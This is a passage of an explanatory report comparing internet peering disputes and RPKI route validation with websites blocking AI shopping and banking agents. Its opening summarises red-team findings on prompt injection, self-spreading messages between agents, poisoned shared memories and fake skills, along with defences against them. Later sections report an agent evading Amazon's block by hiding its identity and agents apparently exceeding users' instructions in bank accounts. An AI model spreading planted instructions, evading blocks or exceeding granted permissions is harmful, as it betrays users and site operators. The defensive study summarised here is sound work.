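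These measurements show how models and registries can fail, but not how many owners depend on each one, so we can't use them to estimate how large a shared failure would be. Developers' safety tests don't provide that estimate either. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies peace and security, notes that such tests mostly cover a single company's models, and that no framework requires laboratories to test how their agents interact with other laboratories' agents.

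### Safeguards and their side effects

Owners can't rely on better models alone. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved. Other safeguards can limit how far a failure spreads, though each has drawbacks.

Removing hidden comments stopped every attack that had succeeded in the GitHub test, but it also removed every legitimate hidden instruction. In the study of shared files, a classifier caught all the infected memories from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues had more success with a short warning about self-spreading ideas. With the warning in place, none of the more than 150 messages they tried against Claude Haiku 4.5 spread beyond the first agent it reached. Most owners could easily add the warning today, although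 a subtler attack might still get past it.

A signature on a tool would let an owner confirm who published it and that nobody had altered it since. It would not have shown whether the 14 fake skills were safe, because their publisher could have signed them too. Signatures could make an attack spread faster if someone stole a popular publisher's key and agents installed every signed update automatically. Waiting a day before installing an update would give others time to find a problem, but would also delay urgent fixes.

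Moltbook limited new accounts to one post every two hours and older ones to one every 30 minutes. This slowed Zenity's researchers, but they got around it by opening more accounts. Rate limits therefore work poorly where accounts are easy to open, and they also restrict honest agents posting corrections. In some of the laboratory conversations, an agent with the warning persuaded an infected agent to remove the planted text, and a strict limit on messages would slow such repairs too.

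**Delays.** Letting a fifth of the agents switch in each round kept prices steady in the example, but it would be harmful if supplier A began sending out faulty goods. After five rounds, about 1,970 of A's 6,000 customers would still be buying from it. As with route flap damping, a delay that prevents needless changes can also hold back a necessary one. Agents could reduce this harm by waiting before they respond to a small price difference but acting on a safety warning as soon as they have verified it.

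**Circuit breakers** stop activity automatically when it passes a limit. The official report on the flash crash describes a five-second pause in futures trading at 2:45:28 p.m., after which prices steadied and began to recover. Regulators then added breakers for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), a price move of 10% within five minutes would stop trading in that share for five minutes on every US exchange.

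The two suppliers show why it matters that all exchanges must stop together. Suppose each refuses orders for a round once its price would exceed $12, and B closes because of a fault. Its 4,000 customers go to A, whose price would rise to $14, so A closes too and nobody can buy. If switching had been paused too, A's 6,000 customers would have been unaffected. US regulators could impose a common rule on every exchange, and an online marketplace could do the same for its members. But two suppliers that sell to strangers' agents on the open web would have to agree on a rule themselves.

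## What happens when two networks stop exchanging traffic?

Networks have always had to make their own rules for dealing with one another, usually in agreements between two companies. When such an agreement breaks down, one network may stop exchanging traffic directly with the other, which engineers call de-peering. Some customers of one company can then no longer reach some customers of the other. No technical check would prevent this outage, because every route announcement may be true and every router may be working.

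### Why networks carry each other's traffic for nothing

Peers usually exchange traffic without payment because, between similar networks, the bills would roughly cancel out. *The Growing Complexity of Internet Interconnection* (Faratin, Clark and colleagues, 2008) explains that most of a network's cost comes from building enough capacity for its busiest hour, and carrying a little more traffic adds almost nothing. If two networks are about the same size and send each other about as much traffic, metering and billing would cost more than either could hope to gain.

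Peering also saves both networks from paying a third network to carry the traffic. Faratin and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of 42 networks in which full internet access through a provider cost an average of $25 a month per megabit per second. At that price, two networks that exchanged 1,000 megabits per second would each have saved around $25,000 a month, though large buyers got discounts.

Large networks set conditions for free peering. They typically want links in several distant cities, a minimum volume of traffic, and a ratio between the two directions of no more than 2:1, or sometimes 1.5:1. The ratio matters because a sender that connects with another network in both New York and California can hand over traffic at the nearest link and leave the receiver to carry it across the continent. The long-distance carrying evens out when traffic is balanced, but when one network hosts video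 services and the other serves households, the household network does most of it.

One side usually starts to ask for money at that point. The household network argues that the sender causes its costs. The sender replies that households requested the videos and already pay for their connections. Faratin and colleagues point out that the direction of the traffic can't settle this, because it doesn't show who benefits. They suggest that household networks may have the stronger position, since their customers find it hard to switch and content companies need to reach those customers. Even a small household network will sometimes refuse to peer with a much larger content network.

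Many companies compromise by agreeing to paid peering. The routes are the same as in free peering, but one side pays, either for all the traffic or only for traffic above an agreed ratio.

### Mostly handshakes

Few of these agreements are written down. *Survey of Characteristics of Internet Carrier Interconnection Agreements* (Woodcock and Adhikari, 2011), produced for Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, covers 142,210 peering agreements involving 4,331 networks, about 86% of the world's internet carriers. Of those agreements, 698, or 0.49%, were written contracts. In the rest, the parties relied on a common understanding that they would exchange only routes to their customers and take reasonable care to prevent abuse. When Packet Clearing House repeated the survey in 2016 with about 1.9 million agreements, the share with written contracts had fallen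 to 0.07%.

These percentages count agreements rather than traffic, so a link between two village providers counts as much as one that carries a large part of a country's video. Group agreements also raise the total. One agreement at the Hong Kong internet exchange, a shared facility where networks connect, had 144 members and so linked 10,296 pairs of networks. Most of the connected pairs in Woodcock and Adhikari's data came from group agreements. They also had no complete record of the world's agreements to check their sample against.

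*Interconnection agreements at scale* (Hannigan and Snijders, 2017) calls it a myth that all interconnection depends on a handshake. It argues that informal agreements work for setting up sessions at an exchange but do not protect critical business interests. This is consistent with the surveys if the few written contracts cover the most valuable links, which seems likely.

### Why the usual threat is to disconnect

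A company that has no contract with another and pays it nothing has little to withhold except the connection itself. Levine (2026), in *History of the Economics of the Internet?*, a post to an internet history mailing list, writes that there is not much to put in a contract when no money changes hands, and that "you can just disconnect" if the other side behaves badly.

Disconnecting is a minor nuisance for most networks, because they also pay a provider that can reach everyone. It is much more serious between the largest networks, which buy access from nobody and rely on peering with one another. If two of them disconnect, a third large network that peers with both won't carry traffic between them, even though the physical cables exist. Under the export rule described earlier, it passes a peer's routes only to its own customers, and neither of the two is a customer.

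Networks also have milder ways to apply pressure. Faratin and colleagues describe networks that send traffic by a route that costs the other network money, which they compare to a game of "chicken" because it may raise costs for both. They also describe networks that let a link fill up and lose data instead of expanding it. A network can also peer directly with the other network's customers, so that it depends less on the other network.

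### Cogent's disputes with Level 3, Sprint and Hurricane Electric

Cogent, an American carrier whose customers included many websites, sent large networks much more traffic than it received from them. It was involved in all three of the best-known disconnections.

In 2005, Level 3, one of the largest carriers, told Cogent that their free exchange of traffic was no longer fair and that Cogent should pay. Cogent refused, and Level 3 cut the connection on 5 October. Customers who relied only on Level 3 lost contact with customers who relied only on Cogent. Cogent offered the affected Level 3 customers a year of free service. On 7 October, amid public complaints, Level 3 restored the connection until 9 November to give customers time to make other arrangements. On 28 October, the companies announced a settlement under which they would continue to exchange traffic for free, with payments due only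 if certain obligations were not met.

Sprint had connected to Cogent on a trial basis and decided that Cogent did not qualify for free peering. Sprint wanted payment, but Cogent maintained that it owed nothing. They were already in litigation when Sprint disconnected Cogent on 30 October 2008. Again, this cut off customers on each side who had no other provider. Sprint temporarily restored the connection on 2 November, and the companies reached a longer-term agreement before the end of the year.

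Cogent's dispute with Hurricane Electric, a Californian carrier and early promoter of IPv6, has lasted far longer. Hurricane Electric wanted to exchange IPv6 traffic with Cogent for free. Cogent declined, and neither company bought IPv6 access from a provider that could have supplied the missing routes. By 2009, customers connected only to Cogent could not use IPv6 to reach customers connected only to Hurricane Electric, and vice versa. That October, Hurricane Electric brought a cake with a request to Cogent written in icing to a meeting of network operators. The gap was still open in 2024 and may well persist. Most users never notice it because nearly all popular sites can also be reached over the older address system, IPv4, which is probably why neither company has had to give in.

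### Netflix and the links that filled up

A network can put customers under similar pressure without disconnecting anyone. *Friendship, Feuds, and Fiber*, an article by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, gives Netflix as an example. By early 2014, Netflix's speed rankings showed that its video had been getting slower on Comcast and Verizon for months. Netflix often delivered its video through carriers such as Cogent and Level 3, and the links between those carriers and Comcast were full.

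Netflix argued, roughly, that its viewers had already paid both companies, so Comcast should provide adequate links. Comcast argued that traffic had become much larger and more one-sided, and that Netflix should contribute to the cost of upgrades. In February 2014 they announced an agreement to connect directly, and performance improved.

The quick improvement suggests that the full links were the main cause of the slow video, but it doesn't show who was to blame for them. An outsider can't tell a company that refuses to upgrade a link until it is paid from one that can't agree on how to share the cost. This kind of dispute is also harder to detect than de-peering. All the routes stayed in place, so an engineer who checked only whether Netflix was reachable would have found nothing wrong.

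### A bargaining example

North and South, the invented peers from earlier, show why companies let such disputes happen. Suppose South demands that North pay $4,000 a day for the next 100 days. If they disconnect, North loses $5,000 a day from refunds and departing customers, and South loses $3,000. Their customers lose a further $20,000 a day in missed orders and wasted time.

Both companies would gain from a deal. North would pay up to $5,000 a day to avoid disconnecting, and South would itself pay up to $3,000. But because both would accept a wide range of prices, each has a reason to hold out for a better one.

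If North gives in immediately, it pays $400,000 over the 100 days. If it lets South disconnect and holds out for ten days, it loses $50,000. South may then back down, in which case North pays nothing more. If South doesn't, North can give in and pay for the remaining 90 days, which brings its total cost to $410,000. Holding out therefore risks an extra $10,000 for the chance to save $350,000. It is worthwhile if North thinks there is at least a 3% chance that South will back down.

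South can make a similar calculation. Ten days of disconnection cost it $30,000, and it earns $360,000 if North then gives in, so it should hold out if it thinks the chance of North giving in is above about 8%.

With odds like these, both companies may easily decide to fight. In ten days, they lose $80,000 between them and their customers lose $200,000. The fight only decides which company keeps $360,000. If neither gives in for the full 100 days, the total loss is $2.8 million.

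The customers' losses don't affect either company's decision, because the companies don't pay for them. If each company had to refund its customers $10,000 for every day of disconnection, the total loss per day would still be $28,000, but the companies would bear all of it.

| | Chance of success North needs | Chance of success South needs | Customers' loss in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra refunds | 3% | 8% | $200,000 |
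| Each company refunds $10,000 a day | 31% | 36% | $0 |

Disputes could still happen with refunds, but each company would have to be far more confident before starting one. This simplified example ignores the companies' reputations and the other peers who might demand the same terms. Either could make the companies more stubborn. For example, a network that pays one peer may soon receive bills from several more.

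The size of the losses also helps explain the real cases. When Cogent and Level 3 disconnected, customers' complaints quickly made the losses large. Cogent and Hurricane Electric probably lost very little per day from the IPv6 gap, so they could hold out for years. A shop that blocks another company's purchasing agent may be weighing its losses in much the same way.

### How a second connection protects a customer

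When North and South stop exchanging traffic, Hospital can still reach everyone because it pays both. University pays only South and Bookshop pays only North, so they can no longer reach each other. Only one of them needs a second provider to restore the connection, because the same path works for both. University, for example, could also buy a connection from North, or from a third provider that has routes to both North and South.

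A second connection may not be worth buying only as protection against disputes between networks. Suppose a university loses $2,000 on each day of disconnection and a second connection costs $100 a day, or $36,500 a year. To recover the cost, the university would have to expect disputes to disconnect it for more than 18 days a year. It would more likely buy the connection to guard against ordinary faults, such as cut cables, and would then also be protected from disputes. Few households have a second connection, which helps explain why Comcast's customers had to wait for a deal.

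The threat to stop exchanging traffic is also weaker when customers have more than one provider. Faratin and colleagues note that a network can often avoid a hostile peer by reaching that peer's large customers through their other providers. The peer may then lose revenue as the traffic moves.

### Regulators, courts and the Digital Networks Act

Private deals ended the disputes with Level 3, Sprint and Comcast, and public pressure helped end the one with Level 3. Authorities have decided a few others. In 2012 France's competition authority considered whether France Télécom could charge Cogent for extra capacity. France Télécom's policy was to charge when incoming traffic was more than 2.5 times outgoing traffic. According to ThousandEyes, the authority found that ratio acceptable.

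In 2024 a court in Cologne ordered a Meta subsidiary to pay Deutsche Telekom about €20 million for using direct links between their networks. Meta then ended the direct connection and sent its traffic to Deutsche Telekom's customers through another network. A court can therefore order payment for past use without ensuring that the two networks stay well connected.

Lawsuits are also slow, and the European Commission has used this to argue for a new procedure. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Digital Networks Act*, the commissioner responsible for the proposal says that commercial relationships generally work well, but some companies go to national courts and may wait many years for a result.

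The Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, a broad revision of EU telecoms law, on 21 January 2026. Telecoms operators had long argued that large platforms should help pay for networks because they account for so much traffic, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's Digital Networks Act Leaves Big Tech Untouched, Sparks Net Neutrality Concerns* explains. According to Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026), the proposal contains no network fees and no binding way to resolve interconnection disputes. It offers voluntary conciliation instead, and extends this to content delivery networks, which store copies of popular material close to users.

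Nieminen's *From Fair Share to Ecosystem Cooperation* (2026) describes a conciliation procedure that a telecoms operator, or a company in a closely related business, may request. BEREC, the body that brings together Europe's telecoms regulators, gives an opinion on the case and on ways to cooperate. The national regulator then organises a meeting between the parties. According to BEREC's *Scope of the DNA* (2026), BEREC must give its opinion even if the parties don't take part, so a company could stay away from the meeting and still face an official opinion that its opponent can quote.

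BEREC has doubts about the procedure. In its early assessment, it asked the Commission to clarify why the procedure is needed, what it covers and how it would work in practice (BEREC, 2026). In a later paper, it wrote that interconnection has worked well under market forces, without regulation in advance.

The Act was still being negotiated at the start of December 2026. In June, the Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) recorded that national governments had not finished their first reading and that some questioned whether voluntary conciliation would add anything.

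Members of the European Parliament have proposed stronger measures, though the available descriptions come from opponents. *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn* (Loi, 2026), written for a technology industry lobby, describes the draft by Michał Kobosko, who leads Parliament's work on the Act. The draft would make dispute resolution mandatory and create a category for companies that deliver at least 2% of the EU's incoming internet traffic at peak hours. Loi sees this as a way to force those companies to pay operators, and doubts that anyone could measure the 2% accurately. In late October the responsible committee had not yet amended the draft. A second committee's draft would also make conciliation mandatory, according to *Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026) by the digital rights group epicenter.works.

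A related argument is about whether operators may sell faster delivery inside their own networks. In *Hören Sie auf, an der Netzneutralität zu rütteln, Herr Wildberger!*, an open letter from the German association D64, Lensing (2026) objects that paid priority would favour large American platforms and require European companies to negotiate with many separate operators.

### Should anyone intervene?

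One argument for letting networks settle their own disputes is that these disputes rarely cut anyone off. Faratin and colleagues found little evidence, apart from a few highly visible events, that commercial negotiation had harmed the internet's overall connectivity. The companies also invented paid peering without instructions from a regulator. To set prices, regulators would need information about costs and benefits that companies keep confidential. The prospect of a favourable ruling might also encourage disputes, because an operator that can call on a conciliator has less reason to accept free peering. Lobbyists for the platforms, quoted in TelecomTV's *EC's Digital Networks Act re-lights fair share fuse*, dismiss the conciliation procedure as "regulation for regulation's sake".

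The case for intervention rests on the harm to people who are not party to the agreement. In the example, customers bear $20,000 of the $28,000 lost each day but have no part in the negotiations. Competition protects them only if they can easily switch providers, and households often can't. Complete disconnections are rare, but counting only those understates the harm, because a congested link can affect millions of people without being counted. Faratin and colleagues, writing before the Netflix dispute, were confident that most users seldom notice a failed negotiation, but they were considering whether users could reach a site, not how well it worked.

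The argument against setting prices seems stronger, since BEREC, which represents the regulators, sees no general failure in the market. But a regulator could protect customers without deciding who should pay. It could require companies to give public notice before disconnecting and to keep existing links open while they negotiate, much as Level 3 did for a month in 2005. Or it could require them to compensate customers they cut off. These rules would change the consequences of a standoff but leave the price to the companies. They would do little for customers in a case like Netflix's, where nobody disconnected. To help those customers, a regulator would need to know how full the links were, when they filled up and which company had refused to expand them.

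## Why are companies blocking one another's agents?

A company that runs a website can refuse to deal with another firm's AI agent, much as one network can de-peer another. Amazon, the most prominent example, sued one agent maker in 2025 and blocked another's agent in 2026. Banks, an airline and the review site Yelp have since set limits too. These companies' reasons differ, and a shared technical standard would help with only some of them.

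### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for the user. If the user asks for toilet paper from Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, explains that Perplexity let users keep shopping there with the assistant and got round Amazon's block by leaving out the text that normally identifies a program to a website.

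The dispute then went to court:

- **4 November 2025.** Amazon sues Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law.
- **9 March 2026.** A district court orders Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continues. In the judge's view, customers' permission is probably not enough without Amazon's own. The order is on hold by 17 March, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.
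- **4 August 2026.** The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancels the order.
- **18 August 2026.** Amazon asks the full appeals court to reconsider, according to Yona, in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*.
- **10 September 2026.** The court refuses.
- **21 September 2026.** Amazon files an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that it also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

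The August ruling depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the anti-hacking law applies to a person who enters a computer system without authorisation, and that the judges treated the assistant as a tool. In their view, the customer was the person who entered, because everything passed through the customer's computer and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

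An older precedent supported Amazon. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the same court held that a site could withdraw an outside company's access even if users had shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges in Amazon's case considered the earlier case different because Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

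The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. It considered Amazon's argument that the assistant might not pick the best price or product abstract, and it was not convinced by the company's cybersecurity concerns. The court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The court decided only that Amazon would probably lose its claims against Perplexity under two anti-hacking laws. It left open claims based on contract or other kinds of wrongdoing. It also didn't order Amazon to admit agents, so Amazon may still detect them and turn them away. Ten days after its last appeal failed, Amazon turned away a much larger company's agents.

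### The block on Muse, and others that followed

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon started blocking the agent on the evening of Sunday 20 September. According to Constantin, users saw a pop-up message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to.

Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would visit its store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes secure storage in Meta's system that holds the passwords and lets the agent use them without seeing them. Both claims about passwords may therefore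 be true, because Meta could store customers' passwords without letting the AI model read them.

TechSpot also notes that Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers. If it reaches Amazon from there, Meta may not have the defence that worked for Perplexity, whose assistant operated through the customer's own machine.

Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well, according to TechSpot. By mid-October, some users had reported that OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from a company called Instinct could not use the store. Those reports appear in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), a long extract from an article in The Verge, which also lists limits at other companies:

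| Company | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that try to log in to customers' accounts or act on them |
| Charles Schwab | Agents that try to use customers' accounts |
| Delta Air Lines | Agents that try to book tickets for customers |
| Yelp | Agents whose makers don't pay for its data licence |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's position on 13 October. Within two weeks, Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) listed Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi among the banks that restrict outside agents.

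Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, welcomed Muse the same week Amazon banned it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Meta also reached agreements that let Muse shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy.

### What the companies want to protect

Banks have a convincing security reason to block agents. Some customers give their agents their passwords, which lets the agents do anything the customer could do. The customer may have told the agent only to check a balance, but the bank can't see that instruction or enforce it. If the agent sends money to the wrong person, the bank and the customer may disagree about whether the customer authorised the payment. Dimon argued that open access would expose clients and the bank to unacceptable risks (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*).

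There is less public evidence that agents have caused losses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. But the lack of confirmed losses is a weak argument against the policy, because a bank doesn't need to wait for a large theft before restricting shared passwords.

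Security is probably only part of Amazon's reason for blocking agents. A company that sells through its own website or app also earns money from the visit itself. The Verge's editors call the threat to this income the "DoorDash problem", after the food delivery company. As Briefly's *The DoorDash problem and the great AI browser fight* summarises it, an agent ordering a sandwich ignores adverts, loyalty schemes and suggested extras, so DoorDash would become an interchangeable supplier of sandwiches. Amazon has a lot to lose, because its advertising brought in $68 billion last year, around a tenth of its revenue.

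Perplexity has accused Amazon of caring more about adverts than security. Amazon disputes this, but it also told the court that Perplexity's assistant would degrade the shopping experience, and it objects that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its pages. In its public statement on Muse, Amazon says agents should identify themselves and respect a store's decision about whether to take part, so a store could refuse even an agent that met every security demand. These positions don't prove what Amazon's managers were thinking, but they are hard to explain by security alone.

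Yelp's reason is the easiest to establish, because it told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, calls this "a price list, not a principle". Neely also suggests that other companies may be blocking agents as an opening position in a negotiation. That would fit Amazon, but there is no sign that the banks want a fee.

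Some blocks are accidents. Many websites use software to keep out scrapers (programs that copy their pages) and programs that try stolen passwords. A customer's agent can look very similar to these. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that checks that a visitor is human have stopped agents even at Walmart. Walmart had agreed to let Muse in, which is good evidence that the blocking was accidental. Parvez's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) also lists mistaking agents for scrapers as one cause of blocking.

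Outsiders often can't tell whether a company is blocking agents deliberately. Some users found that their agents had stopped working at Cars.com and Amtrak. Either company might have chosen to block agents, or its security software might have become stricter without anyone thinking about agents. It was similarly unclear whether the link congestion that slowed Netflix was deliberate.

### Is a blocked agent a blocked customer?

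Meta argues that a business that blocks a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Whether this is true depends on how many of those customers come back and buy for themselves.

Suppose a store makes $6 on the goods in an average order. When a person visits the site, adverts and extra purchases bring in another $4. An agent's order brings in only the $6. If the store blocks agents and every customer returns in person, it makes $10 per order instead of $6. If only half return, it makes an average of $5 per blocked order, which is less than it would have made by letting the agents in. Blocking agents earns the store more only if more than 60% of those customers return.

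A small shop that makes the same $6 on goods but only $1 on adverts and extras would need more than 86% of its customers to return. Few people may remember to visit such a shop without an agent's suggestion. This may be one reason Amazon blocks agents while many smaller shops welcome them.

In the same example, if agent makers paid the large store $4 per order, the store would earn $10 whether a customer ordered through an agent or directly. Blocking agents would then only lose it the customers who didn't return to order directly, so it would have no reason to block them. A $2 payment would raise the share of customers who must return for blocking to be worthwhile from 60% to 80%.

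These figures are invented, and none of the companies has published the share of blocked customers who return. The calculation also ignores the cost of fraud and any later effects. If a store admits agents today, most of its customers may start with the agent in a few years, and the agent's maker could then demand a commission or send those customers to a rival. A store could reasonably block agents for that reason even if it loses some sales now.

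### How these blocks differ from de-peering

When a company blocks an agent, the person using it can usually do the job themselves. An Amazon customer, for example, can open the site and place the order. When the internet providers Cogent and Level 3 disconnected from each other in 2005, customers with a single provider had no such option. But some people rely on an agent because they find the website hard to use, and for them a block could be as serious as a disconnection.

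A second agent may not protect a shopper the way a second provider protects an internet customer. If a store refuses every outside agent, switching from Muse to Dots doesn't help. The shopper would need another store, which is easy to find for toilet paper. A block by a bank is much harder to escape, because a JPMorgan customer can't reach a JPMorgan account through another bank.

When a network de-peers another by shutting down their direct link, the other side can't keep using the link by disguising its traffic. But an agent that operates a customer's browser can look like the customer, as Perplexity's did when it stopped identifying itself. Blocks therefore work best against agents that identify themselves, which gives agent makers a reason to hide theirs.

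Another difference is that customers bore most of the loss in the bargaining example about North and South, whereas a customer whose agent is blocked by a store mostly loses time. The agent's maker has a less useful product, and the store may lose a sale. The companies in the dispute therefore probably bear more of the loss, which should give them a stronger reason to settle. Independent merchants who sell through Amazon are an exception, because they can lose agents' orders without having any say in the decision to block them.

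Admitting an agent risks losses because the agent may be able to spend customers' money. Peering can expose a network to leaked routes, but it doesn't give the other network that power. A bank that blocks agents may be protecting the customers it inconveniences, while a network that disconnects a peer over a bill is rarely protecting its customers.

A settlement would also have to cover more. Networks can often peer on a handshake, but a store and an agent maker would need to agree on several things:

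- how the agent identifies itself
- what it may do in a customer's account, and how it logs in
- who pays if it orders or transfers the wrong thing
- what the agent's maker may record about the purchase
- whether the store gets a fee, or some way to show its own offers

Yelp's licence with OpenAI shows that a deal on payment can leave the customer relationship unsettled. Shopifreaks' *Yelp signs a deal with OpenAI to license its reviews* reports that the agreement is not exclusive on either side and that OpenAI may display Yelp's material as it sees fit, even in an obscure place. OpenAI therefore decides how much its users see of Yelp.

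### The standards that rival firms are working on

Several groups of competitors were working on common rules for agents by November 2026. The group most relevant to these disputes includes Meta, Walmart and the payments company Stripe. ClawBeat describes their project as an open standard for communication between agents and businesses, which would give agents a recognised way to deal with online services. All three firms gain when an agent completes a purchase, so we could infer little from their agreement about whether Amazon might join.

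Other efforts are about how agents work with one another. Goodtech's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba gave some of their agent technology to a neutral foundation to avoid splitting the field into incompatible systems. On 22 November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that AI rivals were working together on protocols to let their agents communicate.

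An open letter of 7 December announced another alliance, made up of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and the software company Notion. 凤凰网's *英伟达、微软、OpenAI组建AI智能体联盟，推动跨平台数据互通* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the alliance aims to let users move data and context between agents. Its members may still keep conversation histories and memories inside their own products. The alliance could make it easier to switch agents, but it wouldn't stop shops from blocking them.

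A standard for agents and businesses could help most with accidental blocking. If Muse could prove its identity to Walmart's security software, the software would not have to infer it from Muse's behaviour. Walmart would still have to adopt the standard throughout its site, and the proof would have to be hard to fake, or criminals would use it too.

A technical standard could also remove part of the security problem. For example, a customer could give an agent permission only to view a balance, without handing over a password that also permits transfers. The bank could then see what the customer had allowed and refuse anything else. The agent might still make a mistake within those limits, such as paying the wrong bill, and the standard can't determine who should cover the loss.

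A standard could include a way for companies like Yelp to quote a price and collect payment, which would save each small website from negotiating with every agent maker. The parties would still have to agree on the price.

A standard would help least with disputes over who controls the customer relationship. If Muse identified itself, Amazon would still have the same advertising income to protect, and it could block Muse more easily.

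## What has RPKI fixed, and what has it left open?

RPKI is a technical standard that uses certificates to show who holds which internet addresses. It lets network operators check one kind of claim made by networks they don't know, which is where a route originates. Operators have taken more than a decade to adopt it. If enough networks had been using it in 2008, Pakistan Telecom's false route to YouTube would not have spread far. It would not have helped against Cloudflare's leak of January 2026, because those routes named their true origin.

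### From the registry to the router

Five regional registries, among them RIPE NCC and its North American counterpart, ARIN, hand out blocks of internet addresses. RPKI turns their records into something a router can use. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Next Hop*, describe the main links in the chain:

1. A registry issues a certificate for the addresses that an organisation holds.
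2. Under that certificate, the organisation signs a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). This names a prefix, the network that may originate it and, optionally, a maximum length, which sets how small a block that network may announce.
3. The organisation, or the registry acting for it, publishes the ROA in a public repository.
4. Other networks run programs called validators, which download the ROAs, check the signatures, and reduce everything to a plain list of prefixes, networks and maximum lengths.
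5. The validator sends this list to the network's routers, which compare announcements with it.

A ROA covers an announcement if the announced prefix is the same as the ROA's prefix or lies inside it. The ROA matches if, in addition, the last network in the AS path is the one it names and the prefix is no longer than the maximum length. This gives three outcomes:

- Valid: at least one ROA matches.
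- Invalid: at least one ROA covers the announcement, but none matches.
- Not found: no ROA covers it.

Each network decides for itself what to do with the result. Those that enforce the check reject only invalid routes. They can't also reject "not found" routes, because too many legitimate networks have never signed a ROA.

### The YouTube routes, checked again

Suppose YouTube (network number 36561) had signed a ROA for 208.65.152.0/22 with a maximum length of 22. Pakistan Telecom's network number was 17557.

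| Announcement | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 from 36561 | Valid | Right network, permitted length |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from 17557 | Invalid | Wrong network, and the block is too small |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from 36561 | Invalid | Right network, but the block is too small |
| 208.65.152.0/22 with the path 17557, 36561 | Valid | The path ends with the right network, though the path is forged |

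The /24 from YouTube's own network is the emergency route it announced at 20:07, 80 minutes into the incident. Any of its providers that enforced the check would have discarded that route before it reached the networks that needed it. YouTube could have signed a new ROA for the /24, but *RoVista+* (Chung, 2026) found that ROA changes take 60 to 120 minutes to affect routing. A ROA signed at 20:07 would have taken effect between 21:07 and 22:07, after the hijack ended at 21:01.

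A maximum length of 24 would have made the emergency route valid from the start, but it would also have helped a forger. In the last row of the table, the forged route competes with YouTube's own /22 and has an extra network in its path. With a maximum length of 24, the forger could announce a /24 with the same false path, and routers everywhere would prefer it because it is the smaller block. YouTube would therefore do better to keep the limit tight and sign separate ROAs in advance for any smaller blocks it might need.

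Origin validation can't detect a forged path. In *ARIN at CHI-NOG 13*, network engineer Tony Mattke (2026) recounts that when he asked a speaker from ARIN what prevents an attacker from posing as the legitimate origin, the answer was "Nothing".

### How many networks sign, and how many check

Signing has grown quickly. According to LACNIC, the registry for Latin America, valid routes rose from 14.39% of the IPv4 total in 2019 to 51.14% in 2025. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports 60.3% valid, 37.7% not found and 2.0% invalid early in 2026. By July, ROAs covered 65.58% of IPv4 prefixes and 73.52% of IPv6 prefixes, according to Hurricane Electric figures quoted in Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*. These counts use different methods, so the trend is more reliable than the exact differences between them.

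China accounts for much of the recent growth. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the country's coverage rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after its national registry published ROAs for the main telecoms companies. A single ROA for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975.

Networks that reject invalid routes themselves are harder to count, because a network that does no filtering can still be protected by a provider that does. Chung's team told these cases apart with an experiment on its own addresses. It announced a prefix and gave most validators a correct ROA for it, but gave one validator a ROA naming a different network. Networks that could no longer reach the prefix were relying on that validator, directly or through a provider. If many lost contact at exactly the same moment, a shared provider was probably filtering for them, as Comcast was for 94 networks.

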